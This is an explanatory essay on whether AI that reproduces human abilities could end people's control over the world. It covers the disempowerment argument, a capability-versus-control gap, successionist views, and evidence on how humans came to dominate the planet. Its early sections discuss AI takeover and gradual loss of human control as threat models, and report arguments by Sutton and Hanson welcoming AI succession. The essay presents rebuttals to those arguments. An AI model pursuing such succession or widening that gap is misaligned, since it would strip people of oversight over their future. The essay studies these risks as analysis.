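# Whether AI Automation of Human Abilities Threatens the Human Role in Shaping the World

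## What does it mean to say that people shape the world, and why might AI end that?

Human beings affect the Earth more than any other species. They farm its land, dam its rivers, carry plants and animals between continents, and determine, through laws or neglect, which forests survive. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do what people do with their minds. Some researchers argue that if this attempt succeeds, people could stop being the ones who decide what happens to the world, because machines would then have the abilities that gave people that role.

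Whether they are right depends a good deal on what the human role includes. People do the work of changing things, by ploughing, designing, calculating and persuading. They choose the goals of that work. They can correct course by noticing that something has gone wrong and changing or stopping it. And they receive the benefits, such as food, income, safety or leisure. A person can easily have one of these four parts without the others, as when a slave on a sugar plantation did the work but had almost none of the other three.

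People can also keep control of something without doing any of the work. On a farm where machines sow, weed, harvest and deliver the grain, the owner may still choose the crop, check the yields, stop the harvester when necessary, and receive the money from the sale. But suppose the owner lets the machines choose the crop too, stops checking the yields because they are always good, and after ten years can no longer tell whether a poor harvest was caused by a bad plan or a bad summer. The owner then has less control over the farm, even though the harvester does the same work as before.

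Five terms distinguish these changes. Substitution is a machine doing a task in place of a person, rather than helping a person do it. Delegation is handing a task or decision to a machine while keeping the right to take it back. Control is the ability to set the goals of a process, notice when it departs from them, and correct or stop it. Influence is broader than control. It is the difference people's choices make to what happens, whether or not anyone intended the result. The drivers in a traffic jam all influence it, though none of them controls it. Disempowerment is a lasting loss of people's influence over what happens to them and their societies.

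Substitution and delegation need not be losses. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, treats deference as neither a problem in itself nor a sign of disempowerment. A patient who follows a doctor's advice has delegated a judgement but can still change doctors.

### The argument, premise by premise

The argument that AI threatens the human role runs as follows:

1. Humans have an influence over the Earth that no other species matches.
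2. Certain abilities gave them this influence.
3. AI research aims to reproduce those abilities in machines.
4. Influence goes to whoever has the abilities in the highest degree, or else it stays with people only while someone or something needs them.
5. So people may lose their influence.

The conclusion includes "may" partly because the third premise concerns an aim, which might not be achieved. The second premise leaves open which abilities let people shape the world, and the answer matters a lot to the argument. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024), a catalogue compiled for the research group AI Impacts, includes the objection that humans may owe their dominance less to individual cleverness than to communicating and storing information through culture.

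Still, someone could accept the first three premises and see no threat, since people built engines far stronger than any labourer and went on owning them. The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which uses an "or" to join two different claims, one about machines overtaking people and one about people becoming redundant.

On the overtaking route, influence depends on ability. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021) reproduces a short version of this argument that AI researcher Richard Ngo gave in 2019. Ngo argued that intelligence let humans control the world to the large extent that they do, so entities much more intelligent than humans should end up controlling humanity's future unless there are reliable and feasible ways to prevent it. This is the second species argument, which compares people's prospects under such machines to those of other animals under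 people. On this argument, the outcome depends on both what the machines can do and what people can do to keep them in check.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write that dependence as a gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI(t) stands for the things AI systems can do at time t that have serious consequences. C_control(t) stands for the combined capacity of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor, restrain and interrupt those systems. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than the means of control. Nobody has a common unit for the two, so the formula is shorthand rather than a measurement. As the paper points out, a widening gap would not prove that people had lost control, since safeguards may have margin to spare, and a constant gap may already be unsafe.

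On the redundancy route, people lose influence because their work is less needed, not because a machine defeats or outwits them. An employer listens to the staff partly because the work stops without them. Once machines can do that work, the employer has less reason to listen, even if the machines have no goals of their own and do exactly what the employer asks. Gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence through many small replacements without any machine seizing power, is an example of this route.

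People can lose control of decisions in the same way. In a version that Grace and Young call "loss of control via inferiority", AI systems become much better than people at making decisions, so people hand most decisions to them and thereby lose control of the future, which probably goes badly for people. The catalogue lists two objections. First, people already own software that is far better than they are at its task and makes many "decisions" in carrying out their will, and this does not seem to disempower them. Second, people can keep track of which AI systems deserve trust and make the systems compete for users, much as they avoid being overpowered by companies that are more competent than any individual.

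Both objections are to the inference from "machines make most decisions" to "people lose control", which does need an argument. A navigation app chooses nearly every turn of a journey, and the driver still picks the destination. But the objections also assume that people can tell a trustworthy system from an untrustworthy one and can switch to another, and the farm owner who stopped reading the yields could do neither.

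Many people accept one route, whether loss of work or loss of control, and doubt the other. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) distinguishes the view that nobody could regain control of superintelligent systems once they pursued goals incompatible with human interests from the "replacement doctrine", which holds that AI will take over some or most of the tasks people now do. Those who hold the replacement doctrine range from highly optimistic to pessimistic about the result. Someone can therefore expect machines to do nearly all the work and still be optimistic, which would make no sense if losing the work meant losing control.

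### From Butler's letter to a company's charter

This worry predates the computer. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand, sent a half-joking letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. It applied Charles Darwin's theory of evolution, published less than four years earlier, to machinery. "We are ourselves creating our own successors," Butler wrote, by giving machines a self-regulating power that would serve them as intellect had served humans. He wrote that people would in time be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

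Butler considered both routes. He expected machines to overtake people, but he thought they would treat people kindly because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. He noted that this protection would last only until machines could reproduce without help. The people he describes live comfortably, probably better than before. They keep the work and the benefits but have lost control, which is close to the reverse of the farm owner's position. Butler ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun.

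Butler later reused the piece in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), as Osborne recounts in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*. Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computing, took up the subject in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He observed that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, and concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", in the way that *Erewhon* describes.

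Four years later the third premise became a research programme. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for ten men to spend two months working on the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans", and improve themselves. They did not discuss who would be in charge if machines could do these things.

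I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked under Turing on wartime code-breaking, argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that such a machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, which could design better ones again, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which later quotations often omit. He still believed that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

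The Dartmouth group's conjecture is now a corporate goal. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says in its Charter that it will try to build artificial general intelligence, which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A machine that outperforms people at a job need not replace them, but it gives anyone paying for the work less reason to prefer a person. OpenAI's mission is to make sure that such systems benefit all of humanity. Neither the definition nor the mission settles who chooses the goals or corrects the course. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, addresses this question in *Our principles* (2026). He wants the key decisions about AI to be made through democratic processes, not by AI laboratories alone, and he warns of a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence and the power that goes with it.

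### What would count as a loss

A farm owner who spends a season in hospital while machines run the farm loses control temporarily and can resume it on coming home. Writers on this subject worry most about a permanent loss of control. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent human disempowerment as humanity losing, for good, both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of restoring it. This could happen while people remain alive and prosperous. In their account, people first transfer important authority to AI systems, then their own ability to act and decide declines, and finally the means of restoring it disappear. Each stage needs its own evidence. Proof that people are delegating more does not show that they could not take the decisions back, since they may still hold decision rights, have alternatives to switch to, and run institutions able to revise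 the arrangement.

Humanity's influence also differs from any one person's. The farm once employed workers who lost their jobs and wages to the machines, while the owner lost nothing. On the Sienickis' definition, humanity could still keep its influence if a few dozen people directed all the machines, though nearly everyone else would have lost theirs. An argument that "humans" will stay in control can therefore be sound even if most people will lose their influence.

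*Who's in Charge?* makes a related distinction, starting from the individual. It considers people empowered when they see their situation accurately, know what matters to them and act on it, even if the world still goes against their values. Falling short of this in a particular situation is what the study calls situational disempowerment, which differs from the permanent, structural kind that whole societies might undergo. But the individual failures could add up to the structural one. Suppose that teams of people and AI systems produce work that reflects the people's own values poorly, but do so efficiently enough to outcompete people working alone. Much of the work that matters to an economy or a culture would then drift away from human values, without anyone having decided that it should.

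Some thinkers expect people to lose control to AI but do not think this would be bad. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Sutton* (2025) that succession by AI or by augmented humans is inevitable. He reasons that no authority speaks for all of humanity, researchers will work out how intelligence functions, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time. He thinks people should be proud of this, as they would be of their children. He adds that humanity's record is poor and that most people already have little say over states or atom bombs. The economist Robin Hanson argues in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) that humans now pass on most of what shapes behaviour through culture rather than DNA. He therefore considers AIs that inherit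 human law, music, friendship and inquiry to be descendants, and thinks it is a mistake to fear them like alien invaders. The main reply is that descent from humans guarantees nothing about what the descendants will be like. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), points out that successors might lack consciousness, separate individuals, or anything like art, and that even admirable ones would violate people's rights if they took over by force. He could accept some successors, but he doubts that the acceptable kind will arrive by default. Patel made a similar point to Sutton, saying that Nazis were human too and that nobody would hand power to a coming generation of them just because they were kin. Sutton granted that any change should be voluntary. That is a large concession, because people can consent to a succession or refuse it only while they still have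 control.

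## What gave humans their hold over the planet?

The argument that AI threatens the human role depends on the claim that certain abilities gave people their influence over the Earth. Researchers who study human evolution disagree about which abilities these were. Some credit the reasoning of individuals, some credit what people learn from one another, and others stress cooperation between people who are not related. They all accept that humans are clever, but disagree about how far cleverness would have taken humans without social learning and cooperation. The answer affects how much a machine could do merely by being cleverer than a person.

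### Reasoning against slow defences

Researchers call the explanation based on intelligence the "cognitive niche", a term that Tooby and DeVore introduced in 1987. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *The cognitive niche* (2010), begins with the fact that almost every food except fruit is part of another organism's body. These organisms evolve defences such as speed, armour or poison. The animals that eat them evolve ways past these defences over many generations, but humans can get past them within a lifetime by working out what causes what, and then building a trap, soaking the poison out of a plant or spreading out to drive game together. The plants and animals can evolve new defences only as fast as natural selection allows.

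Pinker describes an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö, a people of the Amazon. The hunters recognised an occupied burrow by the insects around its mouth, filled it with smoke from burning termite nests, and sealed the other exits where they saw smoke rising. They dug several holes and found nothing. Then one man knotted the end of a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it so the others could hear through the ground where the knot was. They dug there and found the armadillo at once. Pinker notes that the hunters had inherited some of this technique and improvised the rest.

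Pinker thinks know-how, language and cooperation among non-relatives evolved together because each makes the others more valuable. Knowledge is unusually good to trade, since someone who teaches a neighbour to fish still knows how to fish. But he thinks culture mostly spreads what people have worked out by reasoning, and he sees no need to give cultural evolution a primary role beyond what people ordinarily call history.

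### What nobody could invent alone

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, accept that humans are probably smarter than other animals but argue that this is not enough to explain human success. No individual, they argue, is clever enough to work out how to live in any of the habitats people occupy. People live in these habitats by relying on cumulative culture, the knowledge and technique that generations build up beyond what one person could invent.

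Few people marooned in November on King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, where winter months average between −25 and −35 °C, could be confident of inventing the techniques the local Inuit used to survive before they froze. The Inuit wore caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness, and sewed them with sinew thread. They lit their snow houses with soapstone lamps that burned seal fat on a moss wick. To catch a seal, a hunter tethered a bit of down over its breathing hole and stood still in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved.

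In 1845, a British expedition under Sir John Franklin set out to find the Northwest Passage with two ships, an extensive library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, and when food ran short the men tried to walk out. All 129 died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, though Inuit had raised children on the island for at least 700 years, as Boyd recounts in *Culture: the Engine of Human Adaptation*. The Inuit name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903, but he learned from the local Netsilik Inuit how to sew clothes from skins, catch seals and drive dog sleds. His expedition survived and became the first to get through the whole passage.

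Boyd and colleagues conclude that intelligence alone is not enough, and the case supports that. But it doesn't show how much intelligence contributed, because the sailors and the Inuit were equally intelligent. They differed mainly in their knowledge, though lead from the tinned food may also have weakened the sailors. Amundsen could learn from the Netsilik, but as Boyd and colleagues point out, nobody has managed to raise a chimpanzee as a member of a human culture.

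An episode in north-west Greenland is stronger evidence, because it happened to people living in their own homeland. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older, more knowledgeable members of the Polar Inuit, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The group lost the kayak, the bow and the leister, a three-pronged fishing spear. They could no longer hunt caribou, and they caught few of the plentiful fish in their streams. They remembered the tools but could not work out how to make them. Their numbers fell until about 1862, when migrants from Baffin Island reintroduced the tools and the Polar Inuit took them up immediately.

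Boyd and colleagues argue that if culture only saved people the trouble of rediscovering things, it would leave a population no better adapted than before. Copying is easier than experimenting, so copiers spread. As they become more common, more of them copy other copiers, and what they learn traces back to someone who may have faced different conditions. Copying stops spreading when the harm from outdated information cancels the benefit of easier learning. At that point the average person does no better than in a population where everyone learns alone.

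Culture therefore has to improve the stock of things worth copying. People can do this by experimenting when the evidence is clear and copying when it is not, by making small changes to a design that already works, and by imitating whoever is most successful. None of this requires much insight. In 1824 Jens Reimer, a hunter in West Greenland, fastened a board to the stern of his kayak to imitate a ship's rudder, hoping to keep the boat steady while he aimed a gun. It worked poorly, but younger hunters copied it anyway. They were embarrassed by their crude versions, so they hid the boards below the waterline and found that they could then shoot from the kayak. Over the next fifty years, small improvements produced the modern kayak keel.

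Some practices work only if people follow them even when their own reasoning suggests a step is unnecessary. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* (Richerson and Boyd, 2020) gives Henrich's example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. People make it edible by long soaking and toasting. Cyanide does serious harm over time even in amounts too small to taste, so a clever cook who skipped a step and noticed no difference could slowly poison the family.

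According to the Living Ideas blog's *Book Review*, Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that the turning point in human evolution came when people became able to pass practices from mind to mind and across generations, rather than when they reached some threshold of IQ. Not all researchers accept this. *Through Time and Across Traits* (2026), a review of explanations of human evolution, still lists the cultural niche as one of several hypotheses, alongside others about diet, long-distance running and social manipulation.

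### Two-year-olds and apes

If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, young children should do better than apes at every kind of task, but if humans evolved to absorb culture, children should stand out first in social skills and gain the rest through schooling. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested these predictions in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) with 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans in Indonesia. Each participant did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours over several days. Some tasks were physical and involved space, quantities or causes. Others were social and required participants to learn by watching, communicate, or work out what someone was looking at or trying to do.

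| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching someone solve it | 86% | 10% | 7% |

Overall, children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but on the social tasks children were right about twice as often as either ape species. This is strong evidence against the idea that humans are just chimpanzees with more of every ability. It is weaker evidence against Pinker's account, which includes language and cooperation as well as reasoning.

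Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the children also did better than the apes at judging causes when they did not have to handle a tool, as in the noise test. The human speciality might therefore be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts, which would fit the cognitive niche quite well. Humans also designed and ran the tests, which might have put the apes at a disadvantage. The researchers answer that earlier studies with these social tasks found no significant effect of using a human partner, and that the children were shyer than the apes. The experiment compares abilities at the start of human development, so it cannot show how much adult reasoning adds later.

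### Cooperation and the size of the pool

Some researchers think cooperation came before much of this cleverness. In *The origins of human cumulative culture*, Migliano and Vinicius (2022) argue that as early humans took up foraging, they came to depend more on one another and on shared knowledge, which favoured cooperation and joint problem-solving. They see advanced human abilities as largely a result of this process, and note that other species have most of the abilities, such as teaching, that were once thought to explain human culture.

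Cooperation also lets people do things that no individual could do, however knowledgeable, such as running a university or an army. Pinker regards these as human reasoning, sociability and language on a large scale, but he adds that the rules of modern institutions do not come naturally. People in organisations naturally favour relatives and friends and defer to authority, so a university has to teach its members that a head of department may demand a bigger office but not agreement with a theory. People therefore need culture to cooperate on this scale, and maintaining a culture itself requires cooperation.

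Henrich calls a group of people who learn from one another a collective brain. Its size may determine which skills it can keep. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, built a model in which everyone in a generation tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous one. The average skill then changes as follows:

change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

- N is the number of people who learn the skill from one another, and ln N is its natural logarithm.
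- α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original. It is larger for skills that are harder to learn.
- β is how widely the copies vary. It is larger when people make very different guesses and mistakes.
- 0.577 is approximately Euler's constant, which comes from the lopsided bell curve that Henrich uses to describe the copies.

Suppose a thousand people try to copy the best bow-maker. Most of their bows are worse, typically by α, but a few are better through luck or experiment. The best new bow is likely to beat the typical copy by β(0.577 + ln N), where β measures how much the copies vary and N is the number of people copying, so the gain grows with N. The next generation copies that bow. Bows improve over time if this gain is bigger than α and get worse if it is smaller.

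Skill holds steady when the two are equal, which happens when the number of learners, N, is e raised to the power (α/β − 0.577). This is about 616 learners for a skill with α/β = 7 and about 4,550 for a harder one with α/β = 9, so a modest increase in difficulty requires more than seven times as many people.

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the islanders had about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Bone tools had disappeared from the Tasmanian archaeological record about 3,500 years ago, and warm clothing had probably gone too. From an estimated population of 4,000, Henrich put the number learning any one skill at 800 to 1,000. By his formula, a thousand learners can sustain skills only up to a ratio of about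 7.5. The model also explains why Tasmanian stone tools improved slightly over the same period, since simpler skills need fewer learners.

Critics have challenged both the example and the model. Read (2012) argued that neither the Tasmanian data nor data on fishing in Oceania support the model. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues made a broader case in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). According to Leiden University's summary, *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016), they found no archaeological data showing that population size directly affects the rate of innovation, and found that the Tasmanian record did not match the models' predictions. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (2014), showed that population matters much less in such models when complexity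 is defined differently.

The Tasmanians may have given up some tools because they no longer needed them. One archaeologist suggested that grease protected them from the cold better than clothing would have. Henrich replied that people in Tierra del Fuego, which is farther south and has a similarly windy maritime climate, also used grease but kept sewn clothes, bows and nets. This comparison is a good argument against climate as a general explanation, but it doesn't show why any particular tool disappeared.

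Comparisons across societies give mixed results. *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) reports that among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food and other resources predicts toolkit complexity better than population density does. It also cites a count in which more than two-thirds of tests failed to support the population hypothesis. But *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that among 40 farming and herding groups, larger ones had richer and more complex toolkits.

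Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that N is the number of people who share information, which a census does not measure. They also cite laboratory experiments in which the size and connectedness of groups affected how much skill they built up. They add that the model does not require everyone to copy the most skilled person. If some people copy their parents instead, skill changes more slowly but the threshold stays the same, as long as at least a few people still look for a better teacher.

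The point about N is fair, but it makes the theory hard to test, because archaeologists can rarely tell how many people in the distant past were learning from each other. The model is more convincing as an account of how a group can lose a difficult skill, as when the Polar Inuit lost their kayaks, than as a history of Tasmania.

### What each account implies for AI

More intelligent animals do not generally dominate less intelligent ones. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024) includes the objection that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but have not clearly dominated them. It also notes that "cognitive abilities" is a very broad term, since a calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic but does not dominate people. Boyd and colleagues similarly observe that chimpanzees solve problems that baffle monkeys, and monkeys are far more intelligent than opossums,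 yet none of these animals has spread across the world as humans have.

The objection shows that more intelligence does not always bring more power. Intelligence could still matter enormously above some threshold, where it allows invention or cumulative culture. Humans may be the only species to have crossed that threshold. If so, we can learn little from other animals about what happens beyond it, and a machine's particular abilities matter more than its rank on a single scale of intelligence.

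If humans gained their hold over the planet mainly through individual reasoning, one very capable AI system could be enough to threaten it. The system would need to find ways past people's defences faster than they could repair them, as the Yanomamö did with the armadillo's. People can also reason and respond within a lifetime, so the system's advantage would have to be large.

If shared culture matters most, a brilliant machine that had to work everything out for itself would be in roughly the position of Franklin's crew. Developers train AI systems on a large part of what people have written down, so these systems inherit much of human culture without having to build it up over thousands of years. But Franklin had a library too, and his men did not learn from it how to catch seals. Much of people's practical knowledge is unwritten, and a system that learned only from text would lack it.

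The outcome would then depend on how well AI systems copy, communicate and add to what they know. Henrich built his formula for people, but applying it to machines suggests how they might differ. Software can copy a trained system exactly, which makes both α and β zero. The copies lose no skill, but they also gain none, because improvement in Henrich's model comes from variation. A million identical systems that all made the same mistakes would not be equivalent to a million independent learners. To improve, they would need to try different things, recognise which worked and pass on the result. If machines can do this well, they could do it much faster than human generations can.

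Recent experiments suggest that culture does not accumulate automatically. *TerraLingua* (2026) placed populations of language-model agents in a simulated world. Under some conditions, they extended one another's creations, formed institutions and accumulated a culture. This required a mutually reinforcing combination of environmental pressure, limits on each agent's mental abilities, and shared artifacts to build on. Under other conditions, the societies collapsed or stopped developing. The researchers conclude that scale, intelligence and creativity do not produce cumulative culture by themselves.

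*Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* (2026) supports the same conclusion. In its simulations, social learning took hold only among agents with intermediate capacity, because those with too little gave others nothing reliable to copy and those with a great deal hardly needed to copy. Humans seem to be an exception, since they are highly capable and still learn most things from others. Very capable machines might share little because they can manage alone. They would then be less like human societies but no less powerful, so their failure to develop culture would not be very reassuring.

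If large-scale cooperation matters most, an AI system's influence would depend on whether it could make and keep agreements with other machines or with people. It could also gain influence by joining institutions that people have already built.

According to the cultural account, a group keeps a difficult skill only while enough of its members practise it and learn it from one another. If machines do the work instead, fewer people learn such skills, and under Henrich's model the hardest ones are lost first.

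## Which technologies changed the face of the Earth?

People's tools limited how far they could change a landscape, however clever and cooperative they were. They opened up woodland and killed off large animals with fire and spears. Ploughs and herds allowed them to replace the plants and animals of whole regions, and their engines and fertiliser altered the air, the rivers and the chemistry of the soil.

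### Fire and hunting

Fire lets a few people alter far more land than they could clear by hand. When they burn a dry woodland, they kill shrubs and seedlings and let in light. Grass grows back first, grazing animals come to eat it, and hunters know where to find them. If people burn the same place every few years, plants that tolerate fire gradually replace those that don't.

In *People have shaped most of terrestrial nature for at least 12,000 years*, Ellis, Gauthier and colleagues (2021) estimated how early people had spread across the land. Using a computer reconstruction of past populations and land use, they classified about 1.4 million hexagons of land, each 96 square kilometres, at 60 dates between 10,000 BCE and 2017. A hexagon with no people, crops, pasture or towns counted as wildland. By this measure, people already inhabited 72.5% of the land in 10,000 BCE, including more than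 95% of temperate woodland. An earlier version of the reconstruction had classified 82% of the land as wildland as late as 6000 BCE.

The estimate changed so much mainly because the newer version spreads early populations more thinly over a wider area. It shows where people probably lived, and Ellis and colleagues infer that these people shaped the land they lived on. The inference is reasonable because archaeologists have found that all human societies of the time burned land, hunted animals or spread useful plants. But the reconstruction leaves out land use before farming, so it cannot show how much land people burned or how heavily they used any one place. It may also underestimate how much land they lived on, since it leaves nearly half of North America empty in 10,000 BCE, which conflicts with much of the archaeological evidence.

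Hunting left a clearer record. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) reports that about half of the land mammal species weighing over 40 kilograms died out between roughly 50,000 and 3,000 years ago. Ritchie (2021) puts the loss at more than 178 species. Large animals are vulnerable because they breed slowly. An elephant, for example, is pregnant for nearly two years. Hunters who killed slightly more animals each year than were born could have wiped out a population over centuries without any one generation noticing much change.

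Researchers still dispute how much of the loss was due to climate. The last ice age ended while many of these animals were disappearing, and the warming changed the plants they ate. People were spreading through North America at about the same time, so the timing there fits either cause. But climate alone does not easily explain why animals that had survived earlier warm periods died out in this one, or why Australia lost its giant marsupials tens of thousands of years before the ice age ended. A changing climate could also have made some species scarce enough for hunters to wipe out. Bar-On and colleagues make the safer claim that human activity "contributed to" the extinctions.

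### Farming and herding

Foragers mostly eat what already grows in a place, whereas farmers remove it and plant something else. Ploughing every year stops the old vegetation from returning, and irrigation lets crops grow where there is too little rain. Herders can use land too dry or steep for crops, because cattle, sheep and goats turn grass, which people cannot digest, into meat and milk.

Early farmers often left fields fallow for years, so their land was a patchwork of crops, young woodland and old woodland. Larger agricultural societies ploughed, irrigated and grazed the same land continuously. For 2017, Ellis and colleagues classify 51% of the land as intensively used, 30% as inhabited but less intensively used, and 19% as wildland. They divide the land into hexagons and count a hexagon as intensively used once crops, pasture and towns cover a fifth of it, so the 51% is not the share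 of land that these uses actually cover.

Vitousek, Mooney and colleagues (1997), in *Human Domination of Earth's Ecosystems*, found that row crops, towns and industry occupied 10 to 15% of Earth's land, and that people had converted another 6 to 8% to pasture. The estimates they gathered of how much land people had transformed or degraded in total ranged from 39 to 50%. They called such totals "a matter of semantics as well as substantial uncertainty", since they depend on whether a grazed savanna or a logged forest counts as transformed.

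Farming also changed rivers and lakes. Vitousek and colleagues estimated that people used more than half of the accessible freshwater runoff, and that about 70% of that water went to agriculture. People diverted so much water before it reached the Aral Sea in Central Asia that the sea shrank drastically. Its native fish died out, a major fishery collapsed, and wind blew salty dust from the exposed seabed.

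Bar-On and colleagues report that the total mass of plants has roughly halved since civilisation began. Crops make up only about 2% of what remains, because a wheat field weighs far less than the forest it replaced.

Farming also changed which mammals live on the land. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) brings together estimates for different dates. In millions of tonnes of live weight, they are roughly:

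| Date | Wild land mammals | People and their animals |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 years ago | 120 | almost none |
| 10,000 years ago | 90 | almost none |
| 1850 | 50 | 200 |
| Today | 20 | 1,050 |

On these figures, wild land mammals had lost only about a quarter of their total mass before farming began, though most of the extinctions had already happened. Most of the decline in mass came later, as people took over the land where the surviving species lived.

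The figures for the distant past are weak, and *The biomass distribution on Earth* itself says they are very difficult to estimate accurately. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that journalists and campaigners have largely ignored this caution. If there were more large plant-eaters than the usual estimate assumes, wild mammals have declined more than the table shows, and the total mass of mammals has grown less.

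The present-day figures are more reliable. Researchers estimate the mass of people by multiplying the population by an average weight of about 50 kilograms, and they use a similar method for livestock. They have global population counts for only about 6% of wild land mammal species and use a statistical model for the rest, but those 6% account for most of the wild land mammal mass.

Bar-On and colleagues found that people and livestock outweighed wild mammals, including those in the sea, by about 23 to one. The newest estimate is closer to 18 to one because researchers revised their estimates, not because wild mammals have recovered. *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (Weizmann Institute of Science, 2025) reports that the total mass of wild mammals has dropped from about 200 million tonnes in 1850 to 60 million.

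### Engines that burn fossil fuel

Before the steam engine, people moved earth, water and goods mostly with their own muscles and those of animals, helped by wind and flowing water. People and animals need food, so any increase in muscle power required more farmland. Coal, oil and gas contain energy that plants and other organisms captured from sunlight millions of years ago. Engines that burn these fuels can work all night and don't need pasture as animals do.

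People used this power to clear forests, dig mines, pump water, ship grain between continents and hunt marine mammals. The total weight of marine mammals fell from about 130 million tonnes in 1850 to about 40 million now, mainly because of industrial hunting in the middle of the twentieth century. Most countries stopped commercial hunting of great whales about 40 years ago, but the Weizmann Institute of Science reports that the whales have recovered only slightly.

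The institute's researchers also compared how much people and animals move, by multiplying each group's total mass by the distance it travels in a year. By this measure, people move 40 times as much as all wild land mammals, birds and arthropods (such as insects) combined. Cars and motorbikes account for about 65% of human movement, but walking alone is six times the animals' total. The study, *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined*, gives an uncertainty of about threefold for wild land animals, which is too small to change which group moves more.

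Burning fossil fuel also changed the air. Bubbles trapped in polar ice show that carbon dioxide stayed near 280 parts per million for thousands of years until about 1800. Vitousek and colleagues report that it had reached 362 by 1997. Scientists traced much of the extra carbon to fossil fuel using carbon-14, a radioactive form that decays over thousands of years. Coal and oil are so old that they contain almost none, so burning them lowered the proportion of carbon-14 in the air. *2026 State of the Climate Report Shows a Planet Reaching Its Limits* (van Deelen, 2026) describes a review of 16 measures, including ice, ocean heat and emissions, which found that Earth's systems are rapidly destabilising.

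Engines also let people quarry and build on a larger scale than before. *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass* (Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues, 2020) compares the mass of everything people have made and still use with the mass of all living things. The first figure comes from records of the materials that economies extract and discard, and the second from surveys of living things such as Bar-On and colleagues'. In 1900, human-made objects weighed 3% as much as living things. Their mass then doubled about every 20 years and overtook the mass of living things, about 1.1 trillion tonnes, in 2020, give or take six years. People now add about 30 billion tonnes a year, which averages out to more than a person's body weight every week for each person on Earth.

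Most of this mass is concrete, gravel and other building material. Buildings and infrastructure weigh about 1,100 billion tonnes, compared with 900 billion for trees and shrubs. The crossover happened around 2013 if human-made mass includes demolished buildings and other solid waste, but it won't happen until the 2030s if the water in living things is also counted. Weight is a poor guide to importance, since the comparison leaves out carbon dioxide and fertiliser.

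### Fertiliser from the air

Plants need nitrogen to make proteins. Nitrogen gas makes up most of the air, but plants cannot use it until something "fixes" it by combining it with another element. Before modern farming, bacteria did most of this, some of them living in the roots of beans and clover. Farmers put nitrogen back into the soil by spreading manure, planting such crops or leaving fields fallow. In the early twentieth century, German chemists learned to make ammonia by combining nitrogen and hydrogen over a metal catalyst at high pressure and temperature. Factories could then supply the nitrogen that farmers had got from animals and bacteria.

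Vitousek and colleagues estimated that living things on land fixed 90 to 130 million tonnes of nitrogen a year before people greatly altered the process. Fertiliser factories fixed less than 10 million tonnes in 1950 and 80 million in 1990. Beans and similar crops added about 40 million tonnes, and burning fossil fuel released more than 20 million. People were therefore adding at least as much nitrogen to the land as all natural sources combined.

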